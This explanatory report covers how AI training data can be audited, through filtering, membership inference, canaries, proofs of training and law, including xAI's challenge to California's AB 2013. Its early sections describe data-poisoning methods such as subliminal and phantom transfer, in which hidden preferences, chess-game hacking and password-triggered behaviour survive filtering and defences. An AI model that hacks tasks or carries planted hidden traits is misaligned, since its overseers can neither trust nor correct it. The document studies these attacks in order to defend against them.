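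Later researchers disagreed about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces the effect to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things, and finds that rewording the prompts usually suppresses it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model's parameters unchanged. They saw no transfer when they fine-tuned the whole model. They also found that the results depended heavily on the test conditions. One student named the wolf in 50% of answers when the test used the same opening instructions as its training, but in only 13% without them.

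Feng, Springer and colleagues later overturned part of that account in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student with the smallest possible LoRA add-on chose cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Nief and colleagues had seen no transfer with full fine-tuning because they used too little data.

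A fondness for cats is harmless, of course. Dubiński and colleagues tested traits that matter more:

- After training on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess, students tried to hack the game in 58% of episodes, compared with 11% for the original model.
- A student answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's. Its training data had no names and no French.
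- A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

How much transferred depended heavily on the setup. The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which a company buying ordinary synthetic text wouldn't have. The letter-counting student learned from the text alone.

A related attack works even between unrelated models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love the United Kingdom, among other targets, and to answer everyday questions briefly. They then removed every answer that a keyword filter or an AI judge connected with the country. Student models from several developers still came to favour it after training on the remaining answers. The team tried 11 defences on the data, including telling the judge exactly how the attack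 worked and having another model paraphrase every answer, but none reliably stopped the attack.

The judge did catch some traces, such as an answer that listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and AI judges could often spot the remaining traces by reading the data, so phantom transfer may be very subtle but not invisible. Its effect also depends on the proportion of poisoned data, since 2,000 poisoned answers in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Unlike Souly's 250 documents, many of these answers would appear in an auditor's sample, but the person reading it would probably mark most of them as fine.

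*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* concludes that standard audits of training data would not catch the hidden signal, which is true of audits that only read the text. An auditor with provenance records can also ask which model wrote the synthetic data, what instructions it had, and whether it shares a base model with the model being trained. These questions are worth asking of any developer that trains on its own models' output.

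### Does removing data change the model?

Cleaning training data can still be worthwhile, even though a few documents can create a backdoor and numbers can transmit a preference. The best evidence so far comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data from which they had removed weapons-related biology. The models trained on filtered data had much less knowledge of that subject, and the team saw no loss in other abilities.

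The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards the team had added after training. This matters most for downloadable models, because anyone with a copy can retrain it even if the developer later withdraws the model.

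A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences the team tested withstood an attacker who combined such prompts with retraining. The stronger filter was also crude, because it deleted every document that contained enough of the listed keywords, 8.4% of the main training data.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a more precise method that removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. It worked better than deleting whole documents, and its advantage grew with model size. But the researchers tested models only up to about 7 billion parameters, and they worry that a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Their classifier also identifies text on related subjects, which is an imperfect guide to what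 makes a model dangerous.

An auditor can therefore establish something useful about what a model is likely to know by confirming that the developer ran a filter like these and measuring the filter's error rate. It is still uncertain whether the benefit holds for a frontier model.

### Why one quality score is not enough

A paper on how a flu virus adapts to mammals is excellent training data for a model that helps design vaccines, but O'Brien and colleagues would keep it out of a chatbot that anyone can download and alter. No single score for the paper could suit the developers of both models.

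Exam questions raise a similar problem. A web page with a question and a clear worked answer is good teaching material, but it spoils the test for any model that trains on it. Xu and colleagues found that 27.7% of MMLU questions were dirty in DCLM-baseline, whose makers had selected it for quality, against 13.5% in an unfiltered crawl from January 2025. DCLM-baseline is larger and covers more years, which probably explains some of the gap, but selecting for quality clearly didn't remove the questions.

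Quality scores don't detect manipulation either. Graf and colleagues ran Ai2's quality classifier on pages with planted comments that had passed the earlier filters, and 47% of those pages passed. Across all the filters, pages with planted comments passed at about the same rate as pages with ordinary ones. This is unsurprising, since a well-written lie can resemble the kinds of text that the classifier scores highly.

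The number sequences are the hardest case for a general score because the same sequences gave one student model a strong preference for cats and had almost no effect on another. No score for the data alone could have predicted both results. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend that audits of synthetic data consider how the developer will use it. A certifier would then need to name the purpose and the training method on the certificate.

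### Which claims could an auditor sign?

| Claim | Evidence | Can the auditor support it? |
|---|---|---|
| This passage is in the corpus | An exact match | Yes |
| About 4% of documents have this fault | A random sample | Yes, if readers can recognise the fault |
| The developer applied its stated filter | Code, logs and a trial rerun | Yes, if the records are sound |
| The corpus has no exact copy of these passages | A search of the full index | Yes |
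| The corpus has no version of this novel | Searches and classifiers | No |
| Nobody has poisoned the data | Any of the above | No |
| A model trained on this data will be safe | Any of the above | No |

If a developer has kept its raw documents, an auditor can check the claim that it filtered them by running the filter again on some of them and comparing the result with what the developer trained on. But Ojewale and colleagues, who recommend keeping the relevant records in a single log, observe that they are often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Even perfect records show only that the developer used its filter, which may be a bad one.

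An auditor who can't certify that something is absent can still report how thoroughly they searched. They could write, for example, "We searched for these 500 passages and found none. We read 4,000 random documents, found no instructions for making weapons, and are 95% confident that fewer than 0.075% of documents contain any." A buyer could rely on a statement like this, although it would be awkward to print on a seal.

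Checking the last claim in the table requires testing the finished model. Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models directly and also had another AI model interrogate them. These tests sometimes detected a problem, but they were less effective when the hidden preference appeared only after a password.

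## Can training data be checked without seeing the corpus?

Few auditors will hold a frontier developer's corpus. Without it, they can test the finished model for traces of particular texts, or ask the developer to prove that the model came from the data it describes. Testing works well for text that the model has memorised but poorly for most other text. Proofs of training are stronger in principle, but nobody is known to have produced one for a model near the frontier.

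### Membership inference, step by step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training data, so a model usually predicts text it has trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't. Membership inference uses this difference in a statistical test to estimate whether a given text was in the training data.

Suppose the online pharmacy in the medicines example suspects that a chatbot's developer trained on its stolen customer records. It could test one record like this:

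1. It runs the record through the model and calculates the loss, the average of −log *p* over all the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A low loss means good prediction.
2. It calculates the loss for other records that it knows the developer never had.
3. It sets a threshold that only a few of those records fall below, say 1%.
4. If the disputed record also falls below the threshold, the pharmacy concludes that the model trained on it.

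The 1% is meant to be the test's false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of real training texts that the test catches. To run the test, a tester needs the model's probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't supply.

Some sentences, such as "Take one tablet twice a day with food," are easy to predict whether or not a model was trained on them. In stronger tests, the tester accounts for this by training reference models on different random subsets of similar data, only some of which include the disputed text. The tester then checks whether the suspect model's loss on that text is closer to the loss of the models trained on it or of those that weren't. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test of this kind, called LiRA. The paper also argued that researchers should judge these tests by how many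 training texts they catch at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less, because a test can do well on average without identifying any single text with confidence. Most earlier tests did badly by that standard.

### How often the strongest test is wrong

Training reference models takes a lot of compute, so for years it was unclear whether membership inference failed on language models because the tests were weak or because the task was too hard. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They used models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and trained them on subsets of C4, a public web dataset.

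The team measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen outside text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When models were trained once on each document, with the usual amount of data for their size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC for the largest model was 0.553.

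Repetition makes a text easier to detect. The AUC for a 44-million-parameter model rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the team trained it with two passes over half the dataset. A popular novel with many copies online is therefore a better candidate for this test than a web page that appears once.

Errors in these tests matter most for anyone planning to accuse a developer of training on a particular text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, and 287 of them were not. Half of the texts they tested were in the training data. If only a tenth had been, the same cut-off would have produced more than three false accusations for every correct one. Many individual verdicts could also flip if the team changed the random order of the training data.

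These models are tiny by current standards, and the results for frontier models could be better or worse. A larger model is easier to test if the amount of data stays the same. But developers normally increase the data along with the model, and Hayes and colleagues found no steady trend with size under those conditions.

Fine-tuning data should be easier to detect, because there is less of it and the tester may have the original model for comparison. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test that uses only the tokens the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Both models usually predict the easy tokens well, so comparing those reveals little. Even where its first choice is wrong, a model fine-tuned on the text gives the correct token a higher probability than the original model does.

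A developer who wants to hide its data can defeat tests that check whether individual texts were used in training. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 7,000 real conversations between doctors and patients. They then posed as a trainer who claims to have used only conversations written by ChatGPT. In every setting they tried, a standard test rated the ChatGPT conversations as the likelier training data. They attribute this to ChatGPT's simpler prose, which is easier for any model to predict. The gap was widest when the trainer had paraphrased the real conversations before fine-tuning.

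### Why many early successes were misleading

According to Hayes and colleagues, several earlier papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 on various language models. To be certain that some texts were not in the training data, the researchers chose ones published after the model's cut-off date and compared them with older texts.

Old and new texts differ in many ways unrelated to training. A pharmacy's records from this year, for example, might mention drugs that didn't exist when the developer collected its data. Software could use such differences to separate the two groups without using the model, and a membership test can accidentally do the same instead of detecting whether the model was trained on a text. When researchers removed the date difference, most of the tests did barely better than guessing.

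One remedy is to compare texts from just before and just after the cut-off. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, point out that this does not test older texts, which are more likely to have been copied widely and memorised. The developer may also have crawled a particular site a year before its official cut-off, in which case the tester is looking for texts that were never in the corpus. Some developers add newer data without changing the official date.

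Zhang and colleagues have a more basic objection, which also applies to future tests. A court needs to know the false-positive rate, which is the chance that the test would flag a model trained without the disputed text. To estimate it, someone would have to train many models on the developer's exact corpus minus that text. Nobody can do this, because the corpus is secret and a single training run is extremely expensive.

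Trying the test on other texts measures how often it wrongly flags those texts, which can differ from how often it would wrongly flag the text in question. Suppose that, by chance in training, half of all models not trained on a text would predict it very well, but none would predict the comparison texts well. A tester would calculate a false-positive rate of zero when the real rate was 50%.

This seems right to me for lawsuits over ordinary text, though it leaves room for careful research on models whose data is public.

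*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a wrapper for existing tests that limits the expected share of accusations that are wrong. The paper describes this as very challenging because the data's underlying distribution is usually unknown. A novelist checking for a 20-year-old book would have particular trouble, since few comparable texts are certain to be missing from the corpus.

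Near-copies of training data also cause errors. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag items that merely resemble something in the training data. In their hypothetical court case, the accused company discredits an auditor's evidence by demonstrating this to the jury. Text is especially prone to the problem. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the corpus may overlap heavily with documents inside it, while a lightly edited copy of a training text no longer matches the original.

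### Testing a whole dataset

A tester can combine weak signals from many texts, an approach researchers call dataset inference. Suppose a newspaper has 1,000 published articles and a comparable unpublished draft of each. A model trained on neither should predict the published version better in about 500 pairs. It would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in 550 or more, so a result that high would be evidence that the model trained on the published articles, even though no single pair proves anything.

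The same arithmetic magnifies any bias. Editors polish articles before publication, so a model might favour 550 of the published versions without seeing any of them. Zhang and colleagues also show that publication itself can spoil the comparison. They imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but never on the books, would still predict the Harry Potter version better, because those sites are full of his name.

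Huang and colleagues prompt a model to generate text freely, then measure how closely its meaning and vocabulary match the owner's dataset, rather than comparing drafts. Words typical of the clinic's conversations, such as "query" and "consult", still appeared in the model's answers after the trainer had paraphrased the data. They report that the test outperformed existing ones on medical and legal data. But because it compares styles and subjects, it can't identify which records the trainer used, and it might wrongly implicate a trainer who had lawfully licensed very similar conversations.

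### Planting a canary

A data owner can get a valid false-positive rate by preparing in advance. For detection, the owner hides a secret random string, called a canary, in its own pages. The canary tokens that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed are different because they mark documents for developers to delete.

Suppose the pharmacy draws one code at random from a million possible codes and puts it in its web pages. Once the chatbot is released, the pharmacy calculates the model's loss on all million codes and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the real code, that code is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it lands in the top *k* of *N* codes is at most *k*/*N*. If it lands in the top 1,000, the false-positive rate is at most 0.1%. The pharmacy can establish this without reference models or knowledge of the corpus.

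The proof depends on the canary code being drawn at random and on nobody repeating it elsewhere. In practice, getting the code into the model is harder. The owner must plant it before the developer collects the page, so the method can't cover anything already copied. Text extraction may still lose the code, deduplication may remove repeats of it, and a code that survives only once may affect the model too little to be detected.

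A watermark spreads the random signal through the text itself. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the publisher's writing software slightly favours the green ones. A model whose output contains far more green words than chance would produce probably learned from the watermarked text. According to Zhang and colleagues, this can work when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. For a corpus like the Olmo 3 mix, 5% would be almost 300 billion tokens, so the method looks more useful for fine-tuning data. It also requires writers to let software influence their choice of words, which few novelists would do.

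### Extracting memorised text

The most convincing test is to enter the opening of a passage and check whether the model continues it word for word. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the output should be hard to guess and at least two or three sentences long, and that the prompt should be short enough to rule out copying from it. A model is extremely unlikely to produce such a passage by chance, so the tester doesn't need to know how a model that wasn't trained on the text would behave.

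Researchers have extracted whole books from models. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, though most models they tested had not memorised most books. Even a word-for-word copy doesn't show where the developer got the text, which could have come from a pirate library, a licensed edition or quotations on fan sites.

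Failure to extract a text from a model is weak evidence that the text was not in its training data. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that LiRA had correctly identified among its top 1,000. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even the easiest text would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so an auditor relying on extraction would have missed all 713.

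The other tests also can't show that a text was absent. A tester would expect a high loss or an unremarkable canary ranking if the text was absent, but also if it appeared once, early in training. A developer can also train a model to refuse to recite books, which hides the evidence without changing the corpus. Testing can therefore prove that a text was in the training data, but it can't assure a regulator that the data excluded, for example, stolen medical records.

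### Rerunning parts of the training

To show that something is absent, the developer has to cooperate. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a procedure called proof-of-training-data:

1. The developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of every item in its dataset and combines them into a random seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
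2. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights.
3. It gives a verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment of training between two checkpoints.
5. It retrains a few random or suspicious segments and compares the resulting weights with the ones the developer reported.

The seed stops a developer who trained on stolen data from later constructing an innocent-looking dataset that appears to lead to the same weights. With the seed, changing one character of the dataset changes the order of everything in it, and the false order won't match the checkpoints.

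The cheap tests rely on a pattern the team found in several language models, which predict data unusually well just after training on it, then gradually less well. If the developer claims to have used certain documents between the ninth and tenth checkpoints, the tenth should predict them better than the ninth. The verifier can check this with 1% of the data, and the new tests add about 1.3% to the cost of training.

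Retraining takes more compute. It also never reproduces the weights exactly, because hardware varies slightly in how it rounds numbers, so the verifier accepts a segment if the difference between the retrained and original weights is small compared with how much the weights changed during that segment.

Choi and colleagues tried to cheat their own system, using a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The tests exposed invented checkpoints, two training runs spliced together, segments that had skipped some of their data, and a segment to which the team had secretly added computer code equal to 5% of its data.

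But a developer could hide a smaller addition within the tolerance for rounding. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors for this reason. In Souly's experiments, poisoning far less than 5% of the data was enough to create a backdoor. The procedure also excludes reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training, so no one can fingerprint that data beforehand. This is a serious gap now that developers use so much reinforcement learning.

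The verifier in this scheme also sees the corpus. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer could hand over only the fingerprints and supply the data on a sealed computer cluster that both sides trust.

### Open-1B and the price of exactness

Open-1B, from the company Gensyn, is the fullest auditable training run so far. It removes the tolerance for numerical differences when a step is replayed. Anyone can replay one of its 80,957 training steps and should get the same numbers, down to the last bit.

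Repeating a training run on different chips normally doesn't reproduce the model exactly. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions changes the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds away each 4 in turn, but it calculates 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the tiny discrepancies grow over a training run. Donaghy and colleagues forced every chip to use the same order. They also made the random numbers and the sequence of documents independent of how many machines were running.

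The model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and published a fingerprint of the model's state at each step. If a developer had secretly added one document to a step, anyone who replayed that step would get a different fingerprint from the published one.

But someone has to replay the right step. An auditor who picked 1,000 steps at random would have about a 1.2% chance of including any particular one. The original run used 48 high-end chips for almost 28 days, so a single chip of the same kind would need more than three years to replay the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each.

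Exactness made training about five times slower on Gensyn's six machines than with standard software. With the same slowdown, a $100 million run would cost $500 million. To save time, the team used less precise numbers, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text. The model also trained on a tenth as much data as OLMo 2 1B, an Ai2 model of similar size, and averaged 25.4 on benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo. Donaghy and colleagues expect to cut some of the overhead, such as the six seconds that each fingerprint takes.

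The library that makes the arithmetic reproducible is proprietary, so auditors have to rely partly on Gensyn's own software. The audit is also possible only because all the data is public, whereas a frontier developer would have to let auditors replay its training steps in private.

### Proving it without revealing anything

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer keep both the data and the model secret. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to each, then produces a mathematical proof that running a stated training program on the committed data gives the committed model. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to decision-tree models, requires that an honest developer can always convince the verifier, that a developer without a dataset that produces the model can't, and that the verifier learns nothing else about the data or the model.

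Checking a proof is fast, but producing one is slow because the developer has to encode every calculation in a form the proof system can handle. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the published systems, including Kaizen (2024), which needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10.1 million parameters. At that speed, proving as many steps as Open-1B's training required would take more than two years, even for this image model, which is about 160 times smaller than Open-1B.

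Fine-tuning is a more realistic target, since LoRA changes only a small add-on to the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs that take 17 to 31 seconds per step to generate and less than 0.2 seconds to verify. The paper also contains long passages about Wi-Fi sensing, largely unrelated to its subject, so these figures need independent confirmation.

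Liang and colleagues' own system is faster because the developer only has to prove a finished model's loss on some texts. The developer first commits to the model, and the auditor then chooses the texts. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, based on adding up measurements of the model's main operations. The proof doesn't show which data the model trained on. An auditor could use it to run a membership test on a secret model and trust the loss, but the test could still give false positives.

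*ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answers to a dataset that a designated authority has authenticated. In the medicines example, a drug regulator could authenticate a dataset, and a hospital could check that its chatbot used that version. The value of the proof would depend on how carefully the regulator had examined the dataset.

### Secure hardware and signed records

Hardware can be used to verify a calculation with much less extra computation, because the chip does the ordinary arithmetic and then signs a statement about it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can keep programs and data hidden from the machine's owner. It can attest that a particular program ran on data with a particular fingerprint and produced a particular model.

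*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems of this kind. Atlas uses Intel's secure hardware to log each stage of a model's development, and AICert ties a fine-tuned model to fingerprints of its data and settings. However, the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found that Intel's designs can leak secrets.

AIBoMGen produces signed bills of materials without special hardware. The accuracy of an ordinary bill of materials depends on the honesty of the developer who writes it. With AIBoMGen, a neutral platform trains the model and writes the record. The developer uploads its data and settings, and the platform runs a fixed program, fingerprints all inputs and outputs, and signs the record. The record-keeping took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

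Those were small jobs on a single consumer graphics card. Developers can't run their own code on the platform, since that could let them falsify the record. A frontier developer, which writes much of its own training software, would find this hard to accept. Vandendriessche and colleagues also warn that poisoned data in a valid format will pass.

| Method | Demonstrated on | Reported cost | Does the verifier see the data? |
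|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | Language model with 124 million parameters | 1.3% of training for the new tests, plus retraining | Yes, unless a sealed cluster is used |
| Exact replay (Open-1B) | Language model with 1.61 billion parameters | Training about five times slower | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Kaizen) | Image model with 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step | No |
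| Signed bill of materials (AIBoMGen) | Small classification and regression models | About 0.4 seconds per job | No, but it must trust the platform |

### What a proof of training leaves open

At best, these methods prove that certain data produced certain weights, not that the data was good. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a system can prove a weather forecast came from a particular website but not that the forecast is right. A developer could give a valid proof that it trained on the medicines dataset, even though that dataset contains stolen and doctored answers.

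A proof may also cover only the last stage of a model's history. If a company fine-tunes someone else's model and proves every step, the proof still doesn't cover the trillions of tokens used to train the original. Synthetic data creates the same problem. A developer could train one model on pirated novels, have it write millions of stories, and train a second model on those. A proof for the second model would list only the stories. A verifier would also need a proof for every earlier model that supplied weights or text, and few developers could provide one for models they bought or downloaded.

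A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book could learn more from a proof of training than from any test of the model. Once a developer has committed to a specific corpus and proved that the model was trained on it, an auditor could search that corpus in a sealed environment and report whether it contains an exact copy of the book. The search would not cover the training data of any earlier models used to build this one.

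## What legal obstacles stand between an auditor and a corpus?

A developer can generally invite an auditor to examine its corpus. Few do, partly because copyright owners could use the findings against the developer in court. When a government tries to compel access, the developer can argue that the Constitution protects its secrets. It may be illegal for the auditor even to view some material, such as images of child abuse. Still, authors and newspapers suing OpenAI have searched its training data under court supervision, so confidential inspection is possible.

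### xAI's case against California

The leading constitutional case concerns public disclosure rather than audits. On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing the law, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. xAI posted a short summary the next day as a precaution, but feared that the state would demand more. It made three constitutional claims in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

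xAI first argued that California was taking its property. Under the Fifth Amendment, a government must pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. xAI claimed secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. For example, many developers might collect legal texts from courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia, could gain an advantage that it would lose once rivals read about it.

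xAI argued that this was a taking under either of two legal tests. In a "per se" taking, the government appropriates the property outright. In a "regulatory" taking, a rule interferes with the property too much, given the economic harm, the rule's purpose and what the owner could reasonably have expected. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no one who has won a per se claim over trade secrets. The regulatory claim is more conventional. It helps xAI that the law reaches back to models released since 2022, because a company can't go back and decide to stay out of California. But Hattingh doubts that anyone investing in such a new industry could reasonably have expected it to stay unregulated.

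xAI's second claim was that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. It added that the exemptions for security, aircraft and defence systems favour some viewpoints over others, an argument that Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls weak. Its third claim was vagueness. The law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI complained that it couldn't tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages.

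In response to xAI's challenge, California argued that the state's AI data disclosure law requires developers to disclose only factual and commercial information, not trade secrets, and gives them enough guidance, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

### Why the judge refused to block the law

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026 because it had not shown that it was likely to win on any of its claims. xAI did establish its right to sue. The state would not rule out enforcing the law against the company, which made the threat of enforcement credible (PPC Land, 2026).

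xAI's property argument was too abstract. The company argued that differences between developers' datasets matter, but never alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. The judge criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, so a company that described its secrets in more detail, perhaps under seal, might do better.

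The speech claim was closer, and it turned on how strictly the court should review the law.

| Level of review | What the state must show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal, on the early record |
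| Relaxed review (*Zauderer*) | The required statement is factual and uncontroversial, and the duty is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | California, on appeal |

Judge Bernal chose the middle level because he saw the summaries as commercial speech, which informs people about a product they might use. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. He said that a consumer might want to know whether a model had trained on certain medical data before relying on it for medical questions, and that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use or that the law required more disclosure than necessary.

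On vagueness, he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint and that the law lists what a summary must cover.

If a summary as thin as OpenAI's satisfies California's law, xAI will struggle to show that the law takes any trade secrets, but the state will also have trouble showing that the law helps consumers. Requiring the names of particular datasets would make the summaries more useful but also strengthen xAI's claim.

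### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

Several groups filed briefs supporting California in July 2026. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summary to an ingredient label and asked for relaxed review. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against governments, also wants relaxed review, arguing that accurate information about a product helps people decide as both consumers and citizens. AI researchers and two policy organisations told the court that undisclosed data can hide personal information,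 illegal material and leaked test questions (MLex, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026). It can, but a high-level summary would seldom reveal any of these.

The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The court had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the lower court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over.

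The ruling will concern only the temporary block, but its reasoning could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad free speech decision for xAI could endanger laws in California, New York and Illinois that require published safety reports. A decision based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten those laws less. A lawyer opposing xAI told Transformer that he expected the courts to lean towards California.

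### Why a confidential audit is easier to defend

An audit law could avoid much of this dispute, because a developer that lets an auditor search its corpus isn't making a statement to the public. Judge Bernal's analysis started from the fact that AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public, not just report to the government. Requiring the developer to publish the auditor's report, as Illinois does, could still raise free-speech objections. The Institute for Law & AI warns that any law compelling a company to publish information about its products triggers First Amendment review, and that drafting matters more than many policymakers assume.

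The property claim is also weaker, since a trade secret survives if everyone who learns it must keep it secret. xAI complained, among other things, that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential. California's SB 53 lets frontier developers redact trade secrets from their safety documents, which Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve against such claims. Hattingh thinks controlled disclosure to regulators could serve part of the public interest, though journalists and independent researchers would lose the chance to find problems the regulator missed.

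The timing of an audit law also matters. In the *Monsanto* case, the Supreme Court found that the company could reasonably expect secrecy only for pesticide data it had submitted while federal law promised confidentiality. If a state set out an auditor's rights before a developer assembled its next corpus, the developer could hardly claim that it didn't expect the inspection.

xAI's own motion contains some support for audits. To prove that training data is secret, it cited a court order protecting OpenAI's data in a lawsuit by authors. But that order governed how the authors' side could inspect the data, so it also shows that inspection need not destroy a secret. xAI even argued that reports from "outside certifiers" who test models would help consumers more than information about datasets.

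The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches of businesses, so compulsory inspection raises a legal question that AB 2013 doesn't. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police demand hotels' guest registers without first giving the hotels a chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. A law letting officials search a corpus on demand could fail for the same reason. Legislators could solve this by letting developers object before a search. They could also require the developer to hire an auditor, as Illinois did, although it is less clear how far the Fourth Amendment restricts an audit that the state requires but a private auditor conducts.

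An auditor can promise to keep its findings confidential, but a court can still order the auditor or the developer to hand over a report that is relevant to a lawsuit. For most developers, the main concern is copyright lawsuits.

### How copyright discourages good records

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. He ruled that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books.

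The judge then let authors sue Anthropic as a group over two of the pirate collections, whose catalogues made it possible to identify the books. He left out a third, Books3, whose records were poorer. The perverse lesson for developers is that poor records can protect them from a group claim.

US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. Anthropic's settlement covered roughly 482,000 works, for which damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. The company settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. That is a sensible remedy for the authors, but it means that a future auditor can't search the files.

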